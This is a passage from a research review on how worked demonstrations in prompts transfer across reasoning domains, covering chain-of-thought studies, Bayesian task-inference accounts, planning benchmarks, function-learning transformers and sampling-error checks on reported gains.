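| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 64.4 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1 | 64.2 |
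| Reasoning about a different problem | 11.0 | 64.5 |

When the demonstrations contained invalid reasoning steps, text-davinci-002 kept 81% of the accuracy it had with valid ones, and 73% of the gain over demonstrations without reasoning. It did not imitate the invalid reasoning, and when its final answers were right, the steps behind them were nearly always sound. Valid and invalid demonstrations led to different outcomes on 196 questions, and the invalid ones did better on 62 of these.

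The clearest support for this view comes from Flan-PaLM. Demonstrations whose reasoning concerned a different problem raised its score from 21.8% to 64.5%, as high as valid demonstrations did. These demonstrations cannot have taught the model how to solve the problems, so they must have prompted it to use what it had already learned.

The middle column of the same table supports the format view less. Putting the steps in the wrong order reduced text-davinci-002's performance far more than making them invalid, as the structure view would predict. A defender of the format view could answer that disorder is also a style the model can copy. When the team shuffled only the wording around the numbers, 14 of 20 sampled answers were also disordered.

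The 11.0% in the last row is probably not a bad sign for cross-domain prompting. The demonstrations in that row paired a question about chocolates with reasoning about someone's hair, and 15 of 20 sampled answers also strayed from the question. An ordinary cross-domain demonstration, such as the hall problem, answers its own question, so it doesn't show the model an answer that strays.

Experiments by Qin and colleagues support this view. They prepared one small set of biology questions and one of math problems, checked the answers by hand, and used the same examples for every test question. GPT-3.5 scored 77.9% on GSM8K with the biology set and 75.7% with the math set. Llama 3 8B showed a similar difference, 76.8% to 75.8%. On the harder MATH problems, GPT-3.5 did better with the math set, 36.8% to 34.9%. Biology questions contain little that would help solve math word problems, so if the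 examples helped, it was probably by showing the kind of worked answer needed.

Qin and colleagues attribute most of the differences among examples to whether the answers are correct. Yet when they replaced the answers in the model-written math examples with random numbers, accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 3.6 points, a drop about as small as Min and colleagues had found for labels. The choice of examples still matters, even among irrelevant ones. On a set of puzzles about the timing of events, accuracy was 60.0% with relevant examples, 57.1% with biology questions and 44.3% with questions on assorted other topics.

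### Shifting belief among tasks and styles

A formula from probability theory makes the view more precise. Suppose that a model has learned many ways of continuing a text, and let $c$ stand for one of them, a combination of a task and a style of answering. With demonstrations $D$ and a question $x$, the probability of answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid D,x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\;P(c\mid D,x).$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to give this answer when it answers in way $c$. The second is how much weight it puts on $c$ after reading the prompt. Demonstrations appear only in the second factor, so they can make the model favour a better way of answering but cannot make it more skilled at answering that way.

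Take a model that reasons stepwise on 60% of questions. It is right 80% of the time when it does so and 40% of the time when it answers at once. Its accuracy is

$$0.60\times 0.80+0.40\times 0.40=0.64.$$

If demonstrations raise the share of stepwise answers to 95%, accuracy becomes

$$0.95\times 0.80+0.05\times 0.40=0.78.$$

That is a transfer gain of 14 points, and the model has learned no reasoning structure at all.

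Such a shift takes little evidence. Raising the probability of stepwise reasoning from 60% to 95% raises its odds from 1.5 to 19, a factor of about 12.7. Two demonstrations are enough if each is about 3.6 times as probable in the stepwise style as in the direct one. Their subject matter doesn't affect this ratio if it is equally common in both styles, so arithmetic demonstrations would work as well as logic ones.

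The model in this example can never exceed 80%, and if it already reasoned step by step 95% of the time, demonstrations could add at most 2 points. The view therefore predicts that gains should shrink as models come to reason without prompting. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that demonstrations mainly align the output format in recent strong models, which fits this prediction.

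This account goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). A document usually sticks to one subject, so a model has to infer that subject to predict the next word well. When a prompt contains many examples, the model infers what they share in the same way. Xie and colleagues supported this with proofs and with small models trained on artificial text.

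Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, object that the original proof assumes text from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that may be too crude a picture of language. In their own version, the model has to work out what each label means in the current prompt. If $z^*$ is the correct assignment of meanings and $T$ the number of examples, the average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct label) satisfies

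$$\text{average loss}\;\le\;\frac{-\log P(z^*)}{T}$$

under their assumptions. An assignment with a prior probability of one in a thousand has $-\log P(z^*)\approx 6.9$, so the bound is 0.69 after 10 examples and 0.069 after 100. Calling bad films "positive" is a rare assignment, and the formula therefore allows a model to learn it but suggests that it needs more examples.

Both theories assume that the demonstrations and the question belong to the same hidden task, and cross-domain prompts violate that assumption. To cover these prompts, $c$ has to have parts. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) let the inferred hypothesis include the task, the expected kind of input, the handling of distractors and the solution format. In the prompt about Iris and the parking, the model would then infer the task from the question itself and only the style (brief steps,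 then an answer on its own line) from the seats problem. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) measures which components of a concept a model recovers from its demonstrations, and a cross-domain version would be useful here.

Once $c$ has parts, however, one of them could be "use each result in the next step", which would make the structure view a special case of the same formula. The formula is therefore compatible with both views. They differ over the further claim that only format and general style carry over from one domain to another.

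Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, argues that this view fails even within a single domain. Six small models without instruction training had to label descriptions as "dog" or "cat". After eight demonstrations all labeled "cat", their accuracy on dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% after a balanced set. When the labels were varied nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu reasons that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative and fall back on the sensible answer.

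That objection holds only if every $c$ is a sensible task. A learner that also considers the hypothesis "the answers come from this odd list" would behave much as these models did. Either way, the finding is a problem for cross-domain prompting, because demonstrations borrowed from another domain usually have different labels from the target task.

### One demonstration, fifty pairs of tasks

Chatterjee and colleagues provide the best data on this. They combined ten source tasks with five target tasks and placed one demonstration, retrieved for its similarity in meaning, before each question. Each demonstration contained only an input and a label, so the model had no worked reasoning to imitate.

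ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, is one of the two targets on which LLaMA-2 7B scored below 5% zero-shot, apparently because the model seldom named an option. One example of part-of-speech tagging raised its accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 4.6% to 33.8%. The example shows that a short label should follow the input, though it teaches no science and contains no option letter.

In an appendix to the study, the team measured how much of the gain came from learning to give a legal answer. They removed this benefit by repeating the experiment with only the legal answers allowed, taking the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

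| LLaMA-2 7B | Free answer | Legal answers only |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, zero-shot | 4.6 | 38.8 |
| ARC-Challenge after a tagging example | 33.8 | 35.2 |
| Financial-Phrasebank, zero-shot | 34.1 | 36.3 |
| Financial-Phrasebank after a tagging example | 1.4 | 50.5 |
| All five targets, zero-shot | 18.4 | 41.6 |
| All 50 pairs of source and target | 38.1 | 41.3 |

On ARC-Challenge, a gain of 29 points becomes a loss of almost 4. If the model was right 38.8% of the time when it named an option, its zero-shot score of 4.6% would mean that it named one in only about 12% of its answers. On the financial sentences, what looked like severe negative transfer becomes a gain of 14 points. Over all 50 pairs, the average gain of about 20 points disappears. For the 13B model, the average gain shrinks from 8.9 points to 2.3.

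Instruction training has a similar effect. The chat version of LLaMA-2 7B had already learned how to answer and averaged 54.0% zero-shot over the five targets. Borrowed demonstrations lowered its average to 49.5%.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe four kinds of error, with examples from the 13B model:

- *Repeating the source's labels.* After a tagging example, the model answered a question about the mood of a financial sentence with "NNP CD NNP CD", a string of word-class tags.
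- *Junk.* After an example of marking names in a sentence, it answered "NNNNNN", which belongs to neither task. The correct answer was "neutral", so it may have mixed that word's first letter with the demonstrated habit of giving one mark per word.
- *Copying the answer of a similar example.* The demonstration asked which object in the solar system reflects light and orbits a planet, with the answer D, the Moon. The question asked which set of objects shines only by reflected light, and the model wrongly answered D again.
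- *Ignoring the instructions.* After a true-or-false example, it answered a science question with "fluorescence". That was the right option, but the instructions asked for its letter.

The first and third are both label copying, though one copies a type of label and the other a particular answer. The fourth isn't a mistake about science. The printed prompts also suggest why a tagging example helped on one target and ruined performance on another. The tagging and financial mood prompts both use the headings "Sentence" and "Label", while the science prompts use "Question" and "Answer". Repeating the same headings may make a model more likely to continue with the same labels.

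### What format leaves unexplained

The choice of source task still matters when the model is restricted to valid answers, which is the best evidence against the view that examples only set the format. Under this restriction, LLaMA-2 7B had a zero-shot score of 59.6% on SciQ, another set of science questions. A CommonsenseQA example raised it to 65.6%, while an example of judging whether two questions were duplicates lowered it to 27.2%, close to guessing. On the financial sentences, an example of sorting news by topic raised accuracy from 36.3% to 63.3%. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that gains tended to be larger when the model's internal activity was similar for the descriptions of the source and target tasks.

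Some of this may still be an effect of format, in a wider sense, because a demonstration can bias a model towards one of the valid answer letters. That bias could explain a score near chance, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of 27 points.

The choice of example within a source also mattered. When the team picked examples at random instead of by similarity, LLaMA-2 7B scored 0% on 7 of the 25 pairs they tried. With random CommonsenseQA examples it scored 0% on all four multiple-choice targets, compared with 33.0% to 65.6% with similar ones. Random and similar examples from one source have the same format, so format alone can't explain the difference. Still, a score of 0% suggests that the model wasn't giving valid answers, because always answering "A" would get about a quarter of most of these tests right. The content of the example apparently affected whether the model named an option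 at all.

Wrong labels did more damage here than in the work of Min and colleagues. Chatterjee's team put random labels on examples from the target task, not the source task, and the results were close to guessing. GPT-3.5 fell from 74.6% zero-shot on ARC-Challenge to 24.0% with one such example. LLaMA-2 7B rose from 4.6% to 25.1%, as the format view predicts for a demonstration that conveys only the allowed answers. But borrowed demonstrations with correct labels often gave better results than these random labels, so they must either convey something more or mislead the model less.

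Qiu and colleagues separated correctness from format more carefully. They gave models 32 film reviews with correct labels, then edited some to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can't say this film is wonderful" was labelled negative. Every demonstration and question came with the same instruction to answer "positive" or "negative". Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell as the share of edited examples grew, in some cases below the zero-shot level. The task, the possible labels and the layout had stayed the same, so the models must have responded to the content of the reviews.

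Transfer between reasoning domains is most usefully tested with prompts that already specify how to answer, as in Liu and colleagues' study of six test sets. Their system prompts ask for reasoning and a final line in a form suited to each test, such as "Final answer: A". Demonstrations raised Gemma3-27B's score on LogicalDeduction by 6 to 12 points over these instructions alone. A demonstration may enforce a format better than an instruction does, so some of this gain could still come from more reliable formatting. Counting the zero-shot answers that broke the required form or skipped the reasoning would show how much. Any gain on questions where the model had already reasoned in steps and answered in the required form would need another explanation.

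## The view that examples teach narrow procedures

If examples teach narrow procedures, a model learns only the sequence of operations (multiply, subtract, halve) from the hall seats problem. The examples should therefore help less when a new problem is longer, needs a step they lacked, or combines steps they showed separately. Following the procedure where it doesn't apply should make answers worse, which would explain why ten worked examples with the wrong scientific formula reduced accuracy below the zero-shot level.

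### Splitting a problem into parts

Much of the early evidence concerns problems harder than the ones in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used demonstrations that split a problem into smaller ones and solve them in order, using earlier answers to help with later ones. For the baker with 6 trays of rolls, the smaller problems would be how many rolls there are, how many remain after the sale, and how many bags those fill.

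The table compares this method with ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations on code-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family. SCAN tests whether a model can translate commands such as "walk twice and jump" into sequences of actions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Joining the last letters of 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
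| SCAN, long action sequences | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| GSM8K, problems with 5 or more steps | 39.1 | 45.2 |

The letter demonstrations used lists of only two or three words, and the GSM8K prompt contained a single two-step problem. So the model could extend a procedure well beyond the examples in its prompt, at least when those examples showed how to build a longer answer from a shorter one.

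Zhou and colleagues report that demonstrations of splitting math problems don't teach a model to split commonsense questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They give no accuracy figures for this, so it is an experienced team's observation, not a measured result. It is plausible because a math word problem usually states the quantities the solver needs, whereas the Aristotle question mentions neither when he lived nor when laptops appeared, so the solver has to think of asking for both dates. The two problems can have the same structure once someone has split them, but finding the split is the hard part.

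Splitting a problem into the right subproblems was hard for the model even within arithmetic. The team found that it could solve almost every GSM8K problem if a person supplied the right subproblems.

### Proofs with a missing rule

The closest test on logic is PrOntoQA-OOD, an extension of the made-up-word proofs described earlier. Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples*, where "OOD" (out of distribution) means that the test problems differ systematically from the demonstrations. The original PrOntoQA used only modus ponens. The extension covers six rules:

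| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Every brimp is green. Ada is a brimp. So Ada is green. |
| Joining with "and" | Ada is green. Ada is kind. So Ada is green and kind. |
| Separating an "and" | Ada is green and kind. So Ada is kind. |
| Adding an "or" | Ada is green. So Ada is green or tall. |
| Proof by cases | See below |
| Proof by contradiction | See below |

The team tested FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, LLaMA with 65 billion, GPT-3.5 and PaLM with 540 billion. They checked the written proof and not just the final answer, and varied what the demonstrations left out:

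- *A missing rule.* When the demonstrations used only other rules, the models could still apply several rules they had not seen in the prompt. They generally failed at proof by cases and proof by contradiction unless the prompt demonstrated them.
- *A missing depth.* The models had trouble with proofs longer than the demonstrated ones.
- *A missing combination.* After demonstrations that each used a single rule, the models could often write proofs that combined several. In some conditions they did this better than after demonstrations of combined proofs.

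Suppose Ada is a brimp or a larn, every brimp is a tolder, and every larn is a tolder. The goal is to prove by cases that Ada is a tolder.

> Suppose Ada is a brimp. Then Ada is a tolder. Suppose instead that Ada is a larn. Then Ada is a tolder. Ada is one or the other, so Ada is a tolder.

The task is to prove by contradiction that Ada is not a sniv, given that every sniv is blue and that Ada is not blue.

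> Suppose Ada is a sniv. Then Ada is blue. But Ada is not blue. So Ada is not a sniv.

Both proofs contain a statement, introduced by "suppose", that doesn't follow from the premises. The other four rules only add statements that follow from what is already there. Eight example proofs that use only those four rules are good evidence that the next proof should do the same, and a model that follows this pattern will never make a supposition.

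The long proofs and the two rules that needed demonstrations are some evidence that examples teach narrow procedures. But the models also used rules that nobody had shown them and combined rules they had seen only separately, which is hard to explain if examples teach only the procedure shown. The need for demonstrations is also ambiguous. A handful of examples is very little material for learning proof by contradiction from scratch, so the demonstrations may have prompted an ability the models already had, as the format view would suggest. Current models write both kinds of proof without demonstrations, so the results are now mostly useful as evidence about how examples work.

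### Stacking blocks

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that models don't learn general procedures from worked examples. Their main test was Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about moving blocks one at a time into a given arrangement. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a stated order.

The team wrote prompts that ranged from general to highly specific. The "progression proof" prompt, which would suit any planning problem, lists the state before and after each action and explains why the action is legal. The "universal algorithm" prompt shows how to solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table, then building the required stacks from the bottom. The "stacking" prompt shows only how to build the stacks. An even narrower prompt, which the team tested separately, covers only stacks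 in alphabetical order.

These are the percentages of correct plans on 261 of the simple problems:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The table doesn't support Stechly and colleagues' claim that only the most specific prompt comes anywhere near the best improvement. The universal algorithm kept 86% of GPT-4's gain from the stacking prompt, and beat the stacking prompt by 12.6 points on Claude 3 Opus. Its demonstrations include taking towers apart, which these problems never require, so the models must have adapted the procedure to a simpler case.

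The progression proof failed, and two of the models did worse with it than with no demonstrations. But it explains only why each move is legal, not why it is a good move. A reader new to the puzzle would learn the rules from the proof but still have no method for solving the puzzle.

The result on length is stronger. The demonstrations showed stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply once problems had more than a few blocks, although the demonstrated procedure works for a stack of any height.

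One possible explanation is that the models learned the procedure but made slips in carrying it out. Building a stack of $n$ blocks takes $2(n-1)$ actions, because the solver has to pick up and place every block except the bottom one. If a model gets each action right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a correct plan is

$$p^{\,2(n-1)}.$$

With $p=0.95$, that is 81% for 3 blocks, 40% for 10 and 14% for 20.

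The team tried to rule out such an explanation with a different task, simplifying long expressions built from one-digit numbers. Five models got all 118 possible one-step problems right but still failed on long expressions, so the team concluded that the models had not learned the algorithm. But long expressions also require finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly, and the one-step problems don't test either skill.

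Some of their other results fit the format view better than their own view. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, GPT-4 Turbo scored 56.4% zero-shot, 98.9% with correct demonstrations and 96.8% with incorrect ones. It scored 95.7% with the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no demonstrations. The pattern was similar for joining last letters, with scores of 10.0% zero-shot, 51.1% with correct demonstrations, 48.2% with incorrect ones and 52.5% with the phrase. If the model had been following the demonstrated procedure, incorrect demonstrations should have lowered the scores far more.

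### Demonstrations of search

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, reply that earlier prompts showed the wrong thing. An ordinary chain of thought goes straight to the solution, whereas planning often involves trying a move, reaching a dead end and going back. Their method, AoT+, builds on Algorithm of Thoughts, whose demonstrations show this search. AoT+ also restates the blocks' positions at regular intervals, so the model doesn't have to work them out from a long list of moves.

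| Blocksworld, % correct | GPT-4 | Claude | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 35 | 43 | 25 |
| Algorithm of Thoughts | 45 | 66 | 35 |
| AoT+ | 82 | 82 | 77 |

People score about 78% on this benchmark. On a test of planning deliveries by truck and plane, AoT+ raised GPT-4's score from 14% to 80%.

The search in the demonstrations didn't have to be intelligent. The team spliced together random moves from failed attempts and ended each example with steps that reached the goal. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4-era prompting with these random searches scored 70%, compared with 71% for searches guided by human intuition. The examples seem to have helped because they showed a search at all, which supports the structure view or the format view.

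This is convincing evidence, against Stechly's team, that poor results with one style of example don't show that a model can't plan. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because Sel and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each task and so never tested whether example searches from Blocksworld help with deliveries. Restating the state also can't be enough by itself, since the progression proof did that after every move.

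Models have since become much better at these tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that, of 360 new planning problems, GPT-3.5 solved none, the best conventional planning program solved 234 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites valid plans by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks.

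Disguising the names of objects and actions still lowers scores, though Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best planners. Results also vary among recent models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four planning sets without special help, while GPT-5.4 did much worse unless it ran in a pipeline based on a formal planning language.

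The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. The claim that demonstrations teach only narrow procedures may still be right, because the improvement came from training rather than better examples, and a three-block demonstration can teach little to a model that can already arrange 477 blocks.

### Matching on symbols

A more recent experiment isolates the narrow use of examples better than Blocksworld does. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models two simple tasks, each marked by a symbol, and then asked for both at once. For example, a star before a pair of words might mean "replace each word with its opposite", so "\* hot full" becomes "cold empty". A hash after the pair might mean "swap the words", so "wide old #" becomes "old wide". The right answer to "\* rich tall #" is then "short poor".

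The prompts contained examples of each simple task and usually a few of the tasks combined. More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually hurt performance. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the prompts had 30 examples of each simple task instead of 2.

The models often performed only one of the two operations, and the more examples a prompt had of one operation, the more likely they were to perform that one alone. When the team removed the symbols from the combined examples and the question, the number of simple examples had little effect. The models were evidently using the symbols to decide which examples to follow. Similarly, the model answered the financial news task with word classes after seeing the part-of-speech example, which had matching headings.

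Relying on the symbols is reasonable, since nothing else in the prompt identifies the task. The mistake was to follow one symbol and ignore the other. Writing out the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably fix this, but results improved when the team rewrote each simple example as a combined one with a step missing, which showed where its operation belonged. This suggests that a borrowed demonstration of a useful procedure may do harm if the model can't tell which part of the new problem the procedure applies to.

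### Models trained on functions

A theoretical case for narrowness comes from small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on numbers instead of text. In the basic set-up, from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each prompt is a list of inputs and outputs of a hidden function, followed by a new input:

$$x_1,\,f(x_1),\;x_2,\,f(x_2),\;\dots,\;x_k,\,f(x_k),\;x_{k+1}.$$

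The model has to predict $f(x_{k+1})$. After training on many linear functions, it did this for new linear functions about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Because the researchers choose every training function, they know exactly which tasks are new, which is almost impossible with a language model.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of functions in training. Each was a vector of weights $w$, with outputs $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If a model has trained on only $M$ such vectors, its best strategy for the training data is to average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

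$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

This is the shifting of belief among known tasks from the format view, with the training functions as the only possibilities. For functions drawn from the whole space, the best strategy is ridge regression, which calculates the weights from the examples:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

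Here $X$ holds the example inputs and $y$ their outputs.

For example, suppose a model has trained on only two lines, $y=x$ and $y=3x$, with $\sigma^2=0.25$, and the prompt gives the points (1, 5) and (2, 10), which lie on $y=5x$. The line $y=3x$ is closer to these points than $y=x$ and gets nearly all the weight, so the first strategy predicts 9 for $x=3$. Ridge regression estimates a slope of $25/5.25\approx4.76$ and predicts about 14.3, close to the true value of 15.

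Transformers trained on few functions behaved as if they were selecting from remembered functions, and they failed on new ones. Those trained on many functions behaved much like ridge regression and solved new functions nearly as well as possible. In the main experiment, the change occurred between about 16,000 and 33,000 training functions. If its training was varied enough, a transformer can therefore use a prompt to do more than select a remembered task.

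But all those functions were linear. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained models on several families of functions. A model trained on both straight lines and sine waves identified which family a prompt came from and predicted well within it. Its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together in roughly equal parts. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range.

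Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, gave examples of a quadratic function to a transformer trained on linear functions. It made about the same errors as a linear model fitted to those examples, so it was still applying the linear procedure it had learned, about as well as that procedure can fit a quadratic function.

### New tasks from familiar parts

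How far a model generalizes beyond its training tasks depends on what counts as beyond them. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, treated each linear function as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained models on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was above about 120 degrees, the models did well on every direction, including those left out of training. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions already lie within 120 degrees of any given one. Models trained on narrower ranges, from 45 degrees up, showed some ability outside those ranges but did not do well on every direction.

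In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that a very simple attention model can solve new tasks that combine its training directions, even in combinations that never occurred in training, but that its error grows as tasks move outside the span of those directions. For instance, a model trained on some tasks that use directions 1 and 2 and others that use 1 and 3 can handle a task that uses 2 and 3, but not one that depends on a fourth direction.

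Building tasks from steps can multiply them much faster. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks made of $T$ steps, each with $D$ possible operations, which gives $D^T$ tasks. They prove that a suitable learner can master the whole set, with high probability, after training on about

$$D\ln(100\,DT)$$

randomly chosen tasks. With 10 operations and 5 steps, 86 training tasks would be enough for 100,000. The proof assumes unlimited examples of each training task and clearly distinguishable operations.

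The team's experiments used hidden rules about strings of ten bits. Each rule tests whether the bits at two particular positions differ, so there are 45 rules. Transformers that had to answer directly did only slightly better than chance on rules left out of training, however many others they had seen. When the examples also included the intermediate bit, the transformers were nearly perfect on the unseen rules. This is good evidence that written reasoning can turn a new task into a series of familiar ones, much as the models in PrOntoQA-OOD combined rules they had seen separately.

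A model trained on nearly all the tasks can still be unable to solve the rest if the training tasks are badly chosen. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) identifies a related problem, which is that different sequences of operations can have the same effect, and this encourages shortcuts. For example, reversing a list and then sorting it gives the same result as just sorting it, so a model can get the right answer without learning to reverse. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found that small models trained on language-like data handled new sentence structures better when the data had a greater variety of grammatical constructions.

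### From small models to large ones

These models differ from language models in size and, more importantly, in training data. The main model of Yadlowsky and colleagues had 9.5 million parameters and was not trained on text. They say it is unclear how their findings carry over to language, where families of tasks have no clear boundaries. A large language model's training covers both arithmetic and logic, so answering a FOLIO question after a GSM8K demonstration is probably more like doing a familiar task with an unusual prompt than like fitting a sine wave after training only on lines.

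There is some direct evidence of a similar bias in language models. Wang's team gave Llama 3 8B examples in which the answer was the opposite of a word, spelled backwards, so that "hot" should give "dloc". The model was more likely to do the more common task of reversing the word itself, answering "toh". It also scored close to the 10% chance level when it had to learn a random mapping from words to ten labels, but did much better when it could find the same word earlier in the prompt and copy its label. A small transformer trained on the random mapping could learn it, so the task was possible, though it is very unlike anything people ask of a language model.

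The larger gap is that these experiments test new functions but not demonstrations borrowed from another task. In each prompt, the examples and the final question come from the same function. Examples of a line would make little sense before a question about a wave, because the question is only a number and doesn't indicate a wave. But the question about Iris states its own premises and asks for a logical conclusion, so a language model can recognise the task from the question even when the demonstrations suggest a different procedure. The function experiments can't show whether the model follows the question or the demonstrations.

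## Which source domains help which targets

In a study of six test sets by Liu and colleagues, worked arithmetic problems helped a large model with ordering puzzles but did little for its formal logic. The table shows the transfer gains of Gemma3-27B, the largest Gemma model they tested, with GSM8K demonstrations chosen in three ways.

| Target | Zero-shot accuracy | BM25 | Embeddings | Entropy reranking |
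|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicalDeduction | 78.7 | +7.0 | +8.3 | +11.7 |
| FOLIO | 71.1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| PrOntoQA | 98.2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| ProofWriter | 77.3 | +2.7 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| AR-LSAT | 39.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.3 |

Most of these differences amount to a few answers. The FOLIO scores are consistent with a test of 204 questions, so the arithmetic examples produced a net gain of one, three or five correct answers, depending on the method. The losses on AR-LSAT are two or three correct answers out of about 230.

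Transfer from logic to arithmetic is even harder to see. Gemma3-27B solved 93.2% of GSM8K problems without demonstrations, and demonstrations from the logic sets changed its accuracy by −0.1 to +0.5 points. Its accuracy was already near the ceiling, so this doesn't show whether logic examples would help with arithmetic that is hard for it.

### Neighbouring domains

The next table gives the gains for every pair of source and target, again for Gemma3-27B, with demonstrations chosen by embeddings.

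| Source | PrOntoQA | FOLIO | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | AR-LSAT | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | | +5.9 | +5.2 | +10.3 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| FOLIO | +0.6 | | +5.8 | +8.3 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| ProofWriter | +1.4 | +7.4 | | +12.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| LogicalDeduction | +0.8 | +2.5 | +2.8 | | +3.9 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +8.3 | −0.9 | |

In PrOntoQA, FOLIO and ProofWriter, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from given rules. Demonstrations from this group raised scores on FOLIO and ProofWriter by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 1.8 for demonstrations from GSM8K and LogicalDeduction. AR-LSAT gained most from LogicalDeduction, which also consists of puzzles about arrangements. Scores fell for five of the 25 source-target pairs, and GSM8K was the source in three of them.

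All three views of what examples do predict that close domains will help more, so a larger benefit from close domains doesn't help us choose between them. Rule-based test sets share reasoning structures and an answer format, and they call for the same narrow procedures. The LogicalDeduction column is more informative because every source seems to help there, whether or not it resembles an ordering puzzle.

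### Sampling error

Some of these gains are small enough to be chance. If a model has accuracy $p_0$ without demonstrations and $p_1$ with them, on two separate samples of $N$ questions each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{N}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N}}.$$

LogicalDeduction has about 300 questions, so if both accuracies are near the zero-shot level of 77.7%, the standard error of the difference between them is 3.4 points. The same calculation gives about 4.5 points for FOLIO, 4.6 for AR-LSAT and 2.4 for ProofWriter. As a rough rule, a gain should be at least two standard errors to be taken seriously.

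By that rule, all three gains on LogicalDeduction from GSM8K demonstrations pass, though the smallest barely does. No other effect of GSM8K demonstrations on this model passes, whether positive or negative. Among the other sources, nearly all the gains on LogicalDeduction pass, as do the gains of 5.2 and 5.8 points on ProofWriter. No effect on FOLIO or AR-LSAT passes, not even the 7.8-point gain on FOLIO from ProofWriter demonstrations with entropy reranking.

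This test is too strict in one respect, because the model answers the same questions with and without demonstrations. A paired test looks only at the answers that change. With $R$ answers repaired and $B$ broken, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{R+B-\frac{(R-B)^2}{N}}.$$

The 7.8-point gain on FOLIO amounts to 16 more correct answers, but its standard error depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If the demonstrations corrected 22 wrong answers and made 6 right ones wrong, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the gain would be convincing. If those counts were 50 and 34, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the gain could easily be luck. Liu and colleagues report accuracies but not these counts, so the FOLIO gains remain uncertain.

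With ProofWriter demonstrations chosen by BM25, the model's accuracy on PrOntoQA rose from 98.2% to 100%, so it must have corrected all nine of its errors and made no new ones. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, all nine would go the same way about 0.4% of the time.

### The best of four runs

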